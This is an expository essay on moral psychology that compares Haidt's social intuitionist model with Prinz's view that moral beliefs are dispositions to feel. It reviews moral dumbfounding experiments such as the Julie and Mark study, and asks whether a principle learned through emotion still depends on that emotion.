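# Haidt, Prinz and whether learned moral principles depend on the emotions that produced them

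## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Moral psychology studies how people come to regard some actions as right and others as wrong. Philosophers and psychologists in the field have long disagreed about the role of emotion. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) argued that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions with a positive or negative feel, and that people mostly look for their reasons afterwards. The philosopher Jesse Prinz holds that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to feel certain emotions about it, such as anger when someone else does it or guilt after doing it oneself. Both theories make feeling central to morality, which raises the question of what happens to a moral principle when the feelings that produced it have faded.

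A four-year-old boy hits his sister. She cries, his father shouts and sends him out of the room, and he feels wretched. After this happens a few more times, he stops hitting. Forty years later, a colleague asks him whether hitting people is wrong. He sincerely says that it is, as he would state any ordinary fact. He feels nothing and doesn't think of his sister's crying or his father's shouting. How far does his principle still depend on the distress he felt at four?

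### Four questions in one

"Depend" can mean several things in that question. Developmental dependence means that the boy had to feel bad to acquire the principle at all. Present dependence means that the man needs an emotion, or at least a disposition to feel one, to hold the principle now or apply it to a new case. Emotion may also constitute his judgement, in the sense of being part of what it is, as having three sides is part of what a triangle is. Finally, he may need emotion to behave as the principle requires.

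A person can consistently answer yes to the question about learning and no to all the others. Suppose a woman learned her multiplication tables from a teacher who terrified her, and would never have learned them otherwise. Her fear explains why she knows that seven eights are fifty-six. But she doesn't need fear to recall it today, fear is not part of what she believes, and she can calmly work out the price of eight tickets. The man at lunch may be in the same position. Distress drew his attention to hitting when he was four, and he still judges it wrong. He can now recognise a slap as a case of hitting, condemn it, and step between two fighting children without feeling the old distress. The comparison with arithmetic shows only that this combination of answers is coherent. Many philosophers doubt that moral rules resemble arithmetic in this respect, and much of what follows discusses their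 reasons.

Other combinations have defenders. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes a position on which emotion motivates what people do after judging but plays no part in producing the judgement. If that is right, the man could judge without feeling but might still need feeling to act. Avramova and Inbar, in *Emotion and moral judgment*, rank claims about emotion by strength. The weakest is that emotions follow from moral judgements, as when witnessing cruelty upsets someone, and a stronger one is that emotions amplify judgements. Both could be true of a person who would have reached the same verdict without emotion, though perhaps a less severe one.

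A moral judgement may depend on present emotion without being constituted by it. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out an argument he finds most clearly in Prinz, that emotions are necessary and sufficient for moral judgement and therefore constitute it. Eggers points out that this argument needs a further premise, usually unstated, that whatever is both necessary and sufficient for a moral judgement is what the judgement consists of. That premise is open to doubt. If an infection always caused a rash, and nothing else ever did, the rash would be necessary and sufficient for the infection but would still be only its effect.

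In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) separates four roles that empathy, the capacity to share what another person feels, might play in morality. He denies that it is a component of moral judgement, a necessary cause of it, a reliable guide to moral knowledge or what motivates people to act. He assigns these roles instead to anger, disgust, guilt and admiration. For the boy, this would mean that his guilt mattered more than whether he shared his sister's pain.

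### Words for feeling and thinking

*Affect* is the broadest term and covers any felt or automatic state of positive or negative evaluation, from faint liking to rage. An *emotion* is an episode of anger, guilt, disgust or the like at a particular time. A *sentiment*, in Prinz's use, is a standing disposition to have such episodes. Kauppinen (2012), in *Sentimentalism*, explains it as a disposition to respond to certain actions with a range of emotions of blame or praise, directed at oneself or at others. Other writers use the word more loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) applies it to emotions, desires and plans as well as to dispositions to have them.

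The man at lunch feels no emotion while he speaks, but he may well have a sentiment, which is a disposition to feel emotions. If he would flush with anger on seeing a stranger slap a child in the street, his disposition is intact, just as a cup is fragile even when nobody drops it. But he might feel nothing in the street either, and no guilt if he struck someone himself. He would say the same words at lunch in both cases. Because Prinz's theory is about what people are disposed to feel, the man is a hard case for it only if he would feel nothing in any situation.

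Haidt's main contrast is between intuition and reasoning. He defines a *moral intuition* as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with an affective valence (a sense of good or bad, like or dislike) and without awareness of weighing evidence or drawing an inference. *Moral reasoning* is conscious mental activity that transforms information about people in order to reach a moral judgement. Haidt counts both as kinds of cognition, so he warns against treating the contrast as one between emotion and cognition. He suggests that reasoning can run on any rule-following organism or machine, whereas intuition depends on the particular brain and body in which it occurs.

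An intuition requires only a slight feeling of like or dislike, so a finding that intuitions drive moral judgement does not by itself show that anger or guilt does. The man at lunch did not reason his way to his answer, because he went through no conscious steps. Whether he had an intuition depends on whether the bare verdict "wrong" counts as an affective valence when he feels no liking or aversion. His answer does meet Haidt's definition of a *moral judgement*, which is an evaluation of someone's actions or character by reference to virtues that a culture or subculture treats as obligatory. That definition does not require feeling. Elsewhere in the same article, Haidt remarks that moral positions always have an affective component, but he states this as a general fact, which could have exceptions, and not as part of the definition.

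### Hume, Kant and the power to motivate

*Sentimentalism* is the family of views that moral judgement depends fundamentally on emotions or sentiments, and *rationalism* is the family of views that it depends fundamentally on reasoning or inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explanatory sentimentalists, who think that sentiments fundamentally explain why people make the moral judgements they do, from judgement sentimentalists, who think that moral judgements consist at least partly of sentiments or are judgements about them. A thinker can consistently hold either position and reject the other. Other varieties of sentimentalism concern moral facts and moral knowledge.

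David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, and Immanuel Kant, his younger German contemporary, disagreed about the role of emotion in morality. Hume thought that we can learn by reasoning that an action will kill many innocent people, but that reasoning can't lead us to reject the action unless we already care about them. He wrote that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Kant replied that any rational agent could work out what to do by asking whether he could will the principle of his action as a universal law. Someone can calmly ask that question about hitting. *What Roles Do Emotions Play in Morality?* (Kauppinen 2022) describes Hume as taking certain emotions to be necessary elements of moral thought or virtue, and Kant as taking them to be distortions, or at best consequences of judgements made without emotion.

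Hume based moral judgement on sentiment, but he allowed that a good deal of reasoning is often needed first to identify the sentiment's proper object. Joshua May, a present-day rationalist philosopher, argues that people usually reach moral judgements by inference from general principles, and that much of this inference is fast and unconscious. The speed of a judgement is therefore poor evidence about whether sentimentalism or rationalism is right.

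Hume's best-known argument against rationalism turns on motivation. Kauppinen reconstructs it in three steps:

1. Moral judgements motivate people by themselves.
2. Reasoning alone does not motivate anyone.
3. So moral judgements cannot be conclusions of reasoning.

The modern form of the opening premise is *motivational internalism*, the view that making a moral judgement necessarily involves some motivation to act on it. Externalists reply that the motivation comes from elsewhere, such as a separate desire to be a good person. If the man at lunch had no inclination to refrain from hitting, an internalist would deny that he had made a moral judgement. But internalism alone does not require him to feel anything. Kantians reject Hume's claim about reasoning and hold that practical reasoning, or reasoning about what to do, can move people to act.

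Kauppinen also finds a gap in Hume's argument. Reasoning is a process and a judgement is a state of mind, so reasoning that does not itself motivate might still produce a judgement that does. The argument needs the assumption that this cannot happen, which Hume never defends. The distinction between process and state also matters in the hitting case. The boy's upbringing was full of emotion, but we cannot infer from that alone that the principle he holds at forty-four is an emotional state.

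### Telling a moral rule from a convention

Children learn many rules through disapproval, and not all of them are moral. A four-year-old may get much the same scolding for wearing pyjamas to school as for hitting. The *moral/conventional distinction* is between rules that people see as binding whatever the authorities say and rules that they see as binding only because someone made them. The developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel began testing for it in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the method. An experimenter tells a child about a transgression and asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, whether it would be wrong at another school or at another time, and finally why it was wrong. Children typically say that hitting is wrong even with permission, that it is wrong elsewhere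 too, and that it is wrong because it hurts. For conventional offences such as chewing gum in class, they typically say that a change of rule would make the act acceptable. Most children draw this distinction by their fourth birthday, often earlier.

One could put the same questions to the man at lunch. If he says that hitting would be wrong even in an office whose rules permitted it, and wrong because of what it does to the victim, he gives the moral pattern of answers with no feeling at all. Whether the pattern identifies a moral judgement is a matter of dispute. Haidt and the anthropologist Richard Shweder objected that people outside the West treat as moral many offences that fall outside Turiel's categories of harm, injustice and rights. Decades of work by philosophers on the definition of morality also ended without agreement on any single mark of a moral judgement. (Their aim was to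 separate moral judgements from non-moral ones, such as judgements of taste or prudence; whether a given judgement is correct is another matter.)

In *Metaethics and emotions research*, a reply to Prinz, Jones (2006) proposes a different kind of test, arguing that genuine moral judgements must respond to reasons. On her view, someone competent with moral concepts would withdraw a condemnation on learning that disgust induced by hypnosis fully explained it. By this standard the man's calm is irrelevant, and whether his view is a genuine moral judgement depends on whether he would reconsider it if he learned that his father's shouting was its only basis.

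Turiel's work also makes developmental dependence less obvious. He held that children learn that hitting is wrong by seeing its effects on the victim. The philosopher Shaun Nichols, whose account Kauppinen summarises, holds instead that people treat some norms as more than conventional because the forbidden acts cause them empathic distress. The boy saw his sister hurt and felt bad at the same moment, so his history fits both accounts. In the hitting case, we assume that he felt distress, but this doesn't show that he needed to feel it to learn the rule.

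### What kind of memory a principle is

Since 1972, psychologists have followed Endel Tulving in distinguishing *episodic memory*, which is memory for particular events as one lived them, from *semantic memory*, which is memory for general facts. Aronowitz, in *Semanticization Challenges the Episodic/Semantic Distinction*, illustrates the difference with a baseball stadium. The day after a first visit, a person may remember where he parked and how he felt at the security check. After a year of working there, he knows the place well but would struggle to recall where he sat on a given day. Memory researchers call the change from episodic memory to general knowledge *semanticisation*. Loterre's *Cognitive psychology of human memory (thesaurus)* defines it as a process in which episodic memories lose their context over time.

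A *semanticised principle* is one that a person has stored as general knowledge and can recall without reliving the events or feelings that taught it. The man's "hitting is wrong" looks like one. The term comes from memory research, and applying it to the debate between sentimentalists and rationalists extends its use. Aronowitz's own examples include stadiums and folk tales, not moral rules. She also doubts that the two kinds of memory are separate systems, partly because patients who lose one usually show damage to the other. A principle may therefore be more or less semanticised. The term describes how someone stores and retrieves a principle. It leaves open whether recalling the principle still sets off some affect, since a man could forget every childhood scolding and still wince at the word "hitting".

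Prinz comes closest to this idea in *The Emotional Basis of Moral Judgments* (2006), where he remarks that we memorize rules such as "killing is wrong" and can then report them without emotion, much as we can report that bananas are yellow without picturing yellow. So he can accept the calm at lunch as ordinary. The comparison helps less with the man who has lost even the disposition to feel. A person blind from birth can also report that bananas are yellow, having learned it from others, but philosophers disagree about how much such a person grasps of what yellow is. The comparison doesn't settle whether someone incapable of anger or guilt could hold "killing is wrong" in that second-hand way, or whether it would then be a moral belief.

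## Haidt's model of how moral judgements are made

For several decades before Haidt published his model in 2001, most psychologists who studied morality studied reasoning. Lawrence Kohlberg, the most influential of them, asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and then examined the reasons they gave. He held that such conscious reasoning produces moral judgements. On Haidt's alternative, the *social intuitionist model*, a quick intuition normally causes the judgement. Reasoning comes afterwards, if at all, and people do most of it to justify the judgement to others.

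Haidt meant the model to describe how people judge, not to suggest that they judge well. He noted that people who follow their moral intuitions often cause bad and sometimes disastrous results in public policy. He also presented the model as a plausible proposal, not yet an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on other kinds of judgement.

### One quarrel and six links

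The model has six links, which connect the intuitions, judgements and reasoning of one person with those of another. Haidt illustrates some of them with a friend's complaint about a man called Robert. Suppose Maya tells her friend Daniel that Robert promised to help her move house but stayed at home to watch football.

As Maya stands among the boxes, it strikes her that Robert has behaved badly. The thought comes with a bad feeling, and she isn't aware of having reasoned her way to it. Haidt calls this step the *intuitive judgement link*. Daniel then asks what was so terrible about it, and Maya looks for reasons. She says that Robert gave his word and knew she had nobody else to ask. This is the *post hoc reasoning link*, in which someone who has already made a judgement searches for arguments to support it. Haidt expects the search to be one-sided, so Maya won't spend much effort considering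 whether Robert simply forgot.

When Maya gives Daniel her reasons, she is using the *reasoned persuasion link*. Haidt hypothesises that reasons persuade mainly by triggering a new intuition in the listener, and only a little by their logic. If Daniel pictures Maya carrying a sofa downstairs alone, he may suddenly feel that Robert let her down. Through the *social persuasion link*, he may also come to agree without hearing any argument, just because Maya is his friend and she condemns Robert. This link makes friends more likely to agree and people who dislike each other less likely to. Maya and Daniel may repeat this cycle several times. Haidt expects them to converge if at least one of them began without a strong intuition. If they began with strong and opposite intuitions, as people often do when they argue about abortion, he expects their reasons to have little effect or even to drive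 them further apart.

Daniel could also change his mind alone. He likes Robert, and the matter feels trivial to him. But he believes that only an emergency excuses a broken promise, and a football match is not an emergency, so he concludes that Robert did wrong. This is the *reasoned judgement link*, in which someone overrides an intuition by reasoning. Haidt grants that reasoning does cause the judgement in such cases, but he thinks they are rare and occur mainly when the first intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare. In the *private reflection link*, thinking about the situation calls up a second intuition that conflicts with the first. Maya might imagine Robert exhausted after a week of night shifts and feel some sympathy for him. She can then go with the stronger intuition, or choose between the two by consciously applying a rule.

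In Haidt's model, reasoning can change other people's judgements, override a weak intuition and call up a new one. But he claims that people seldom reason privately to a moral judgement that goes against their first intuition.

### What counts as reasoning

How bold that claim is depends on Haidt's definitions. He defines moral judgements as the evaluations people make of one another by the virtues their culture treats as obligatory, and he deliberately leaves a large grey area. For example, people in some health-conscious circles look down on those who eat cheeseburgers, and he is willing to count this as a marginal moral judgement. He defines reasoning more strictly, as a process with steps, at least some of which the person takes consciously, with intention and effort, so sudden insights and gut reactions don't count.

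Haidt therefore counts as intuition some mental processes that other writers call reasoning. For example, Daniel's mind might apply his rule about promises in half a second, without his noticing, and produce a verdict accompanied by a faint feeling of disapproval. A rationalist such as Joshua May could call this an inference from a principle. Haidt would call it an intuition, because Daniel is aware only of the result. They might still fully agree about what happened in Daniel's head. Haidt's model plays down conscious deliberation, but it is compatible with stored rules unconsciously shaping many judgements.

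### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgement

Haidt gives four reasons for his doubt. One is that people have a fast, automatic way of evaluating things, which researchers on morality had neglected. In experiments, people respond to words, faces and photographs as good or bad within a quarter of a second. People who watch a stranger for as little as five seconds form almost the same impression as people who watch for much longer. Haidt argues that Kohlberg's kind of interview hides this process, because a stranger who challenges every answer makes people reason far more than they would among friends.

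He also argues that people reason to defend a position, much as a lawyer defends a client. In one experiment he cites, when people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, they shifted their own stated views towards the partner's before the conversation began. In another, students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted evidence for their own side uncritically and scrutinised the evidence against it.

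A further reason is that people invent explanations for their own behaviour without realising it. Haidt describes an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, who gave people electric shocks. Some participants first took a dummy pill, and the experimenters told them it would cause palpitations and other symptoms that shocks produce. These participants put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only a quarter of them said afterwards that they had thought about the pill. The others made up explanations, and one suggested that building radios at thirteen or fourteen had accustomed him to shocks. Haidt thinks people explain their moral judgements in the same way.

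Lastly, Haidt argues that moral behaviour is more closely linked to moral emotion than to moral reasoning. People who do well on tests of moral reasoning behave somewhat better than others, but they also tend to be more intelligent. He finds that the link between reasoning and behaviour is weak and inconsistent once researchers control for intelligence. As evidence for the role of emotion, he cites psychopaths and some patients with brain damage, who can reason well but feel little and often behave badly.

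These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The evidence about behaviour is compatible with people reasoning their way to judgements and then failing to act on them. The dummy-pill experiment shows that people can misidentify the causes of what they do, but not how often they misidentify the causes of their moral judgements. Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, points out that someone who reasoned her way to a verdict will presumably be right when she later cites those reasons. The research on quick evaluation supports Haidt best. It suggests that intuition could likely produce most everyday moral judgements, but showing that it does would take evidence about moral judgements themselves.

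### How much emotion an intuition needs

Haidt's definition of intuition includes an affective valence, a feeling of liking or disliking, but he denies that the difference between intuition and reasoning is one between emotion and cognition. These claims are consistent because he treats emotions as partly cognitive. For example, someone who gets angry at an insult has recognized that it was an insult. An intuition also doesn't need to involve a full emotion, since even a slight, instant dislike of a stranger's face has a valence.

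His examples and evidence often involve something stronger, such as a flash of revulsion at incest. In a study he conducted with two colleagues, Americans and Brazilians considered offensive acts that the researchers had designed to be harmless, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said that nobody was hurt, but they usually condemned the acts anyway. Whether they said an act would bother them to watch predicted their judgements better than whether they said it was harmful. Haidt takes this as evidence for intuition. But being bothered can mean anything from mild discomfort to horror, so the finding supports a role for affect without identifying any particular emotion. The correlation may also arise because people are bothered by acts they already think are wrong. Haidt cites an experiment with hypnotically induced disgust as more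 direct evidence.

Haidt later made feeling more central to his definition of intuition. He had defined an intuition as a judgement that comes with a valence, but in a 2008 essay he and the psychologist Fredrik Björklund redefined it as an evaluative feeling about someone's character or actions, which may appear only at the fringe of consciousness. In *Moral Psychology*, an online guide to his own work, Haidt calls this essay the most comprehensive summary of the model. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), his book for general readers, he treats moral emotions as one kind of moral intuition and says that most intuitions are too slight to count as emotions. He also softened his claim about reasoning, or at least its tone. The first principle he drew up for a 2007 article is "Intuitive primacy (but not dictatorship)".

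These changes matter for the man who says over lunch, without feeling anything, that hitting people is wrong. Under the 2001 definition, his answer could count as an intuition, but if an intuition is a feeling, however slight, he has not had one.

### Where intuitions come from

The boy in the example learned not to hit through his sister's crying and his father's shouting. Haidt would give those events a smaller part than the story suggests, because he thinks evolution has prepared children to have certain moral intuitions, such as sympathy, reciprocity and loyalty, which their culture then shapes. He takes one piece of evidence from the anthropologist Alan Fiske. Western parents often urge very young children to share and play fairly, with little apparent effect until the children are around four. Concern for fairness then appears suddenly, and children apply it even where nobody has encouraged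 them to and where it doesn't belong. If they were simply absorbing their parents' lessons, we would expect the concern to grow gradually. To Fiske and Haidt, the sudden change looks more like an ability the children already had maturing.

Culture strengthens some of these intuitions and lets others fade. Haidt compares this with how babies hear speech. They can tell apart hundreds of speech sounds, and within a few years they lose some of the contrasts their own language doesn't use. He later developed this idea into moral foundations theory, which describes five innate psychological systems concerned with harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. Each culture builds its own set of virtues on these systems.

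Children pick up much of their local morality by taking part in daily life, often without explicit teaching. In Orissa, in eastern India, rules of purity govern who may enter which part of a temple, and similar rules apply to the rooms of a house and the parts of the body. A child there learns when to take off her shoes and whose feet to touch with her head, and in time the difference between pure and impure feels obvious to her. Haidt contrasts her with an American adult visiting Orissa, who may know the rules but only in a "shallow, factual, consciously accessible way".

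A study by Minoura of Japanese children whose families had moved to California suggests that age makes a difference. Those who spent a few years there between the ages of nine and fifteen came to feel as Americans do about problems between friends. Those who arrived later could state the American norms but never came to feel that they were obviously right. So Haidt recognises a kind of moral knowledge that people can put into words without having the feelings that usually go with it. The man at lunch once had the relevant feelings, whereas the visitor to Orissa and the older Japanese arrivals never did. Their examples therefore don't show whether the man, after losing those feelings, knows that hitting is wrong only in the way the visitor knows the rules about shoes and temples.

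### The place of explicit principles

In Haidt's model, people usually use explicit principles to justify judgements they have already made. He calls these principles *a priori moral theories*, meaning norms that a culture supplies for praising and criticising behaviour. One of his examples is "Unprovoked harm is bad". When someone asks Maya why she condemns Robert, she draws on these norms and finds the principle that promises matter.

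Haidt's best evidence that people may not use the principles they cite comes from young children. Kohlberg found that they often say an act is wrong because the person will get punished. If they judged by punishment, they would accept any act that went unpunished. But Turiel found that they say hitting and hair-pulling are wrong whether or not punishment follows, and other researchers found that they say so even of acts that adults have ordered. Haidt concludes that a child who mentions punishment is offering a plausible reason, perhaps one heard from adults. This is good evidence that the child's explanation is wrong, but it doesn't show that the child judges without a principle. The child could be applying the principle that hurting people is wrong and explaining the judgement badly.

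A principle can also help to produce a judgement. It can settle a conflict between two intuitions, or someone can reason from it to a conclusion that overrides an intuition. Haidt thinks that the ability to override intuitions may be common only among philosophers, who are trained to follow an argument even to a disturbing conclusion. The overridden intuition may still persist, and Haidt borrows the term *dual attitude* for cases where a person states a reasoned judgement but still has a strong intuition against it. Daniel has a dual attitude if he sincerely says that Robert did wrong but still feels, whenever he thinks about it, that what Robert did was no big deal.

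The man at lunch doesn't fit this description, because he has no contrary feeling about hitting. He was also answering a colleague's general question from memory, not justifying an earlier verdict. Haidt designed the model to explain how people react to particular events and stories, and it explains little about how they answer general questions.

Haidt's model also covers how the man might apply his principle. Suppose he sees a stranger slap a child, feels almost nothing, and consciously reasons that the slap was wrong because it was hitting and hitting is wrong. Those conscious steps make this a reasoned judgement in Haidt's sense. Haidt expects such judgements mainly where the initial intuition is weak, and a man whose feelings about hitting have faded has a weak intuition or none. Reasoned judgements, which are rare in most people, could therefore be common in him without any change to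 the model.

### Julie and Mark

If intuitions cause judgements and reasons come later, then people should often keep a judgement after losing every reason for it. Haidt, Björklund and Murphy tested this in 2000 by interviewing 31 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, decide on holiday to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed. When students condemned the act, an interviewer played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

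At the start, 20 per cent of the students said that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, which they defined as the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgement without supporting reasons. The students also declared something wrong without giving a reason significantly more often when discussing Julie and Mark than when discussing Heinz.

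Haidt predicted that distracting people would make them worse at giving reasons for their judgements but would not change the judgements. In 2008 he and Björklund reported a follow-up in which half the participants did a demanding attention task during the interview. The task increased dumbfounding but did not change their judgements. McHugh, McGann and colleagues later confirmed that mental load can make people less likely to give reasons, in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023).

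Some of the 68 per cent who still condemned Julie and Mark may have had reasons that the interviewer had failed to remove, rather than being dumbfounded. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that people don't believe the story is harmless. They asked 24 students to rate how believable they found its assurances, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the couple would keep their secret, about 25 for the claim that their relationship wouldn't suffer, and 20 for the claim that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them.

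Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom condemned the act. None of those who heard the counterarguments changed their minds, and 15 of the 21 agreed at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, which made them dumbfounded by the original standard. But all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of the 21, all 17 admitted that they had been wrong to withdraw their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

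Finally, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester and found 14 who believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable if it harms nobody. Ten of the 14 did not condemn Julie and Mark. When the researchers interviewed the other four, one withdrew her condemnation and another gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable. A third said he had meant only that society disapproves. The fourth saw that his views were inconsistent but kept them all. Royzman and colleagues concluded that one person in 53, or about 2 per cent, was truly dumbfounded.

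That percentage is easy to misread because most of the 53 students had a reason of some kind and so could not have shown dumbfounding. Only three personally condemned the act with no reason available, and one of them persisted. Three people are far too few to estimate how often condemnation survives the loss of reasons. The ten who had no reason to object and didn't object are more of a problem for Haidt, though he could reply that they accepted the story as harmless because it had never revolted them.

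Haidt could make a similar reply about the students who insisted that Julie and Mark would be harmed. He argues that a gut feeling against abortion may cause someone to believe that life begins at conception, and revulsion at incest might likewise cause people to believe that Julie and Mark will suffer for it. Royzman and colleagues accept that judgements of wrongness may have influenced beliefs about harm, but they answer that people who sincerely hold such beliefs still have reasons, wherever the beliefs came from. This shows that the students were not dumbfounded, since dumbfounding means lacking reasons. But the reasons may not have caused the students to condemn the incest, and Haidt's model denies that they did. The same doubt applies to people who object on principle rather than because of harm. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, examines the role of such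 principles in dumbfounding experiments.

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tried to test the causal question directly. They suggested that people condemn Julie and Mark for taking a risk, as they might condemn a drunk driver who got home safely. In their version of the story, the couple were first cousins. People who saw a greater risk of harm also judged the act more wrong, with a correlation of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. In the experiment that measured both perceived risk and disgust, disgust correlated more strongly with judgements of wrongness, at 0.8.

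Stanley and colleagues then had some participants read about three ways the couple might have caused harm, such as a pregnancy or their family finding out. The others read about trivial differences, such as a holiday in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group averaged 5.04 and the second 4.57. The difference is small, but because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it is evidence that thinking about possible harm makes people condemn the act more harshly. A defender of Haidt could say that the list of harms triggered new intuitions. Participants who pictured the family's reaction might have judged the act more harshly because they felt worse about it.

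McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, found more dumbfounding than Royzman did but much less than the original figures suggest. In interviews about four scenarios, people admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of cases and made unsupported declarations in 9 per cent. In two later computer-based studies, 20 per cent and 16 per cent of people chose a statement admitting that they had no reason. These rates rose to 32 and 24 per cent when the researchers also counted bare declarations in written answers, such as "it's just wrong". Dumbfounding therefore seems to occur in a minority of people, but how often depends heavily on what researchers count.

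It is doubtful whether a bare declaration should count. In the survey by Royzman and colleagues, people who wrote things like "incest is fundamentally wrong" were also more likely to hold that violating a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. They may have been stating a principle they regarded as basic. Someone who has kept a moral rule but forgotten how he learned it could give the same answer, and an interviewer would find it hard to tell him from someone judging from a strong feeling he can't explain.

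### When reasoning becomes intuition

Fine accepts that many moral judgements are automatic, but objects that Haidt underestimates what a person's own reasoning can do, at the moment of judgement and beforehand. Her evidence comes mainly from research on stereotypes, which Haidt uses as an example of automatic judgement.

Conscious effort at the moment of judgement can stop an automatic response from deciding the outcome. Pendry and Macrae had people listen to an elderly woman called Hilda describe herself, and told some of the listeners that they would work with her for a cash prize. While listening, everyone had to switch off a light whenever it came on. Those who depended on Hilda for the prize were slower to switch off the light and later described her in less stereotyped terms, which suggests that they were using attention to form a fairer impression of her. Fine concludes that controlled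 thinking can interrupt the path from intuition to judgement.

Fine's argument about earlier reasoning matters more for principles that people learned long ago. Monteith and Voils asked people with little prejudice to rate jokes, some of them racist, while doing a second task that was either easy or highly distracting. Those who had admitted that their reactions to other groups fell short of their own standards rated the racist jokes more favourably when heavily distracted, presumably because they no longer had the attention to correct themselves. Those who had reported no such gap disliked the racist jokes equally in both conditions. Fine takes this as a sign that the second group's unprejudiced responses had become automatic through past effort. If so, people may have first reached some of their intuitive judgements by reasoning.

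However, nobody observed that past effort, and the people without a gap may never have had a prejudice to overcome. Gollwitzer and colleagues avoided this difficulty, though only over a short period, by asking participants to form a conscious intention not to judge the elderly, women or homeless people by stereotypes. The participants then did not show the usual automatic activation of the stereotype. Fine herself says the evidence that reasoned goals become automatic is preliminary.

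PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which researchers told some people to think about reasons when judging moral dilemmas and others to rely on intuition. In all three, those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms, meaning that they were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. The experiments show that private reasoning can affect moral judgements when an experimenter asks for it, but not how often people do it unasked.

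Haidt can accept much of this. His model already allows people to override an intuition by reasoning, or to call up a new one by reflecting, so he and Fine disagree largely about how often people do so. Fine points out that over 90 per cent of people report a gap between how they do respond to stereotyped groups and how they think they should, which suggests that people often question their own reactions. Haidt could answer that noticing the gap falls far short of closing it, and that someone who notices it but still has the old reaction has a dual attitude.

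Haidt also explains how explicit ideas can shape intuitions. In the 1970s Kohlberg set up schools in which students made and enforced the rules and had the same vote as their teachers. Haidt thinks that years of such practice, together with explicit discussion, should gradually tune students' intuitions about justice and fairness. On this account, reasoning can help form intuitions, but mostly through repeated practice with other people.

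Emotion also plays a part in Fine's examples. People with little prejudice tend to feel guilty when they catch themselves responding in a prejudiced way. Monteith and colleagues propose that this guilt helps set up cues that later make these people stop and correct themselves. Someone who trains herself this way begins with a principle, feels guilty for falling short of it, and may end up with a response that needs neither conscious reasoning nor guilt. We can't tell from the speed of that response whether reasoning or guilt did more to produce it.

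## Prinz's theory that moral beliefs are dispositions to feel

Prinz argues that a moral belief is a disposition to feel certain emotions. His theory is about what a moral judgement consists of, whereas Haidt designed his model to explain what usually causes one. Prinz presented the theory in his 2006 paper on the emotional basis of moral judgements and developed it in a book, *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007).

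### Emotions and sentiments

When a dog growls at a postman, the postman's heart speeds up, his muscles tense and his breathing quickens. Prinz holds that the postman's fear is his perception of this pattern of bodily changes. One objection is that fear seems to be about the dog, not the postman's own heartbeat. Prinz replies that a mental state represents whatever it is "set up to be set off by" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A smoke alarm's noise, for example, indicates smoke because the makers built the alarm to sound when there is smoke. In a similar way, fear represents danger and sadness represents loss.

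Prinz, in *Naturalizing Metaethics* (2015), points out that emotions with such a function can be mistaken, as when someone is sad without having lost anything. This allows him to say that moral judgements can be true or false. Emotivists such as A. J. Ayer held that people who call stealing wrong merely express a feeling about it, much as they might by booing. Prinz compares moral words to "icky". Someone who calls a food icky expresses revulsion but also attributes something to the food, even if she couldn't say exactly what.

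A moral belief may last a lifetime but an emotion only minutes, so Prinz identifies the belief with a sentiment, which is a disposition to feel certain emotions. A mother who loves her son may feel worried when he is late, proud when he passes an exam and nothing in particular at other times, but she loves him throughout. Prinz calls the sentiment behind judgements of wrongness *disapprobation*. It also produces different emotions, depending on who has done what to whom.

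Some of the evidence for this variety comes from *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (1999), by Paul Rozin and three colleagues, one of them Haidt. They described offences to students in the United States and Japan, and asked them to match each one with a facial expression or one of the words "contempt", "anger" and "disgust". The students tended to choose anger for violations of someone's rights, contempt for violations of duties to the community, such as disrespect towards a superior, and disgust for violations of purity. These choices show which emotion people think fits an offence, which may differ from what they feel. However, the researchers also found support for the pattern in the faces Americans made when they heard about the offences.

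When the offence is our own, Prinz proposes, we tend to feel guilt if we have harmed someone and shame if we have done something that others regard as unnatural. He asked undergraduates to choose between these two emotions. Over 90 per cent picked guilt for taking something and never returning it, and 80 per cent picked shame for being caught masturbating by a roommate. But only the masturbation case includes a witness, and people may feel shame simply because someone saw them.

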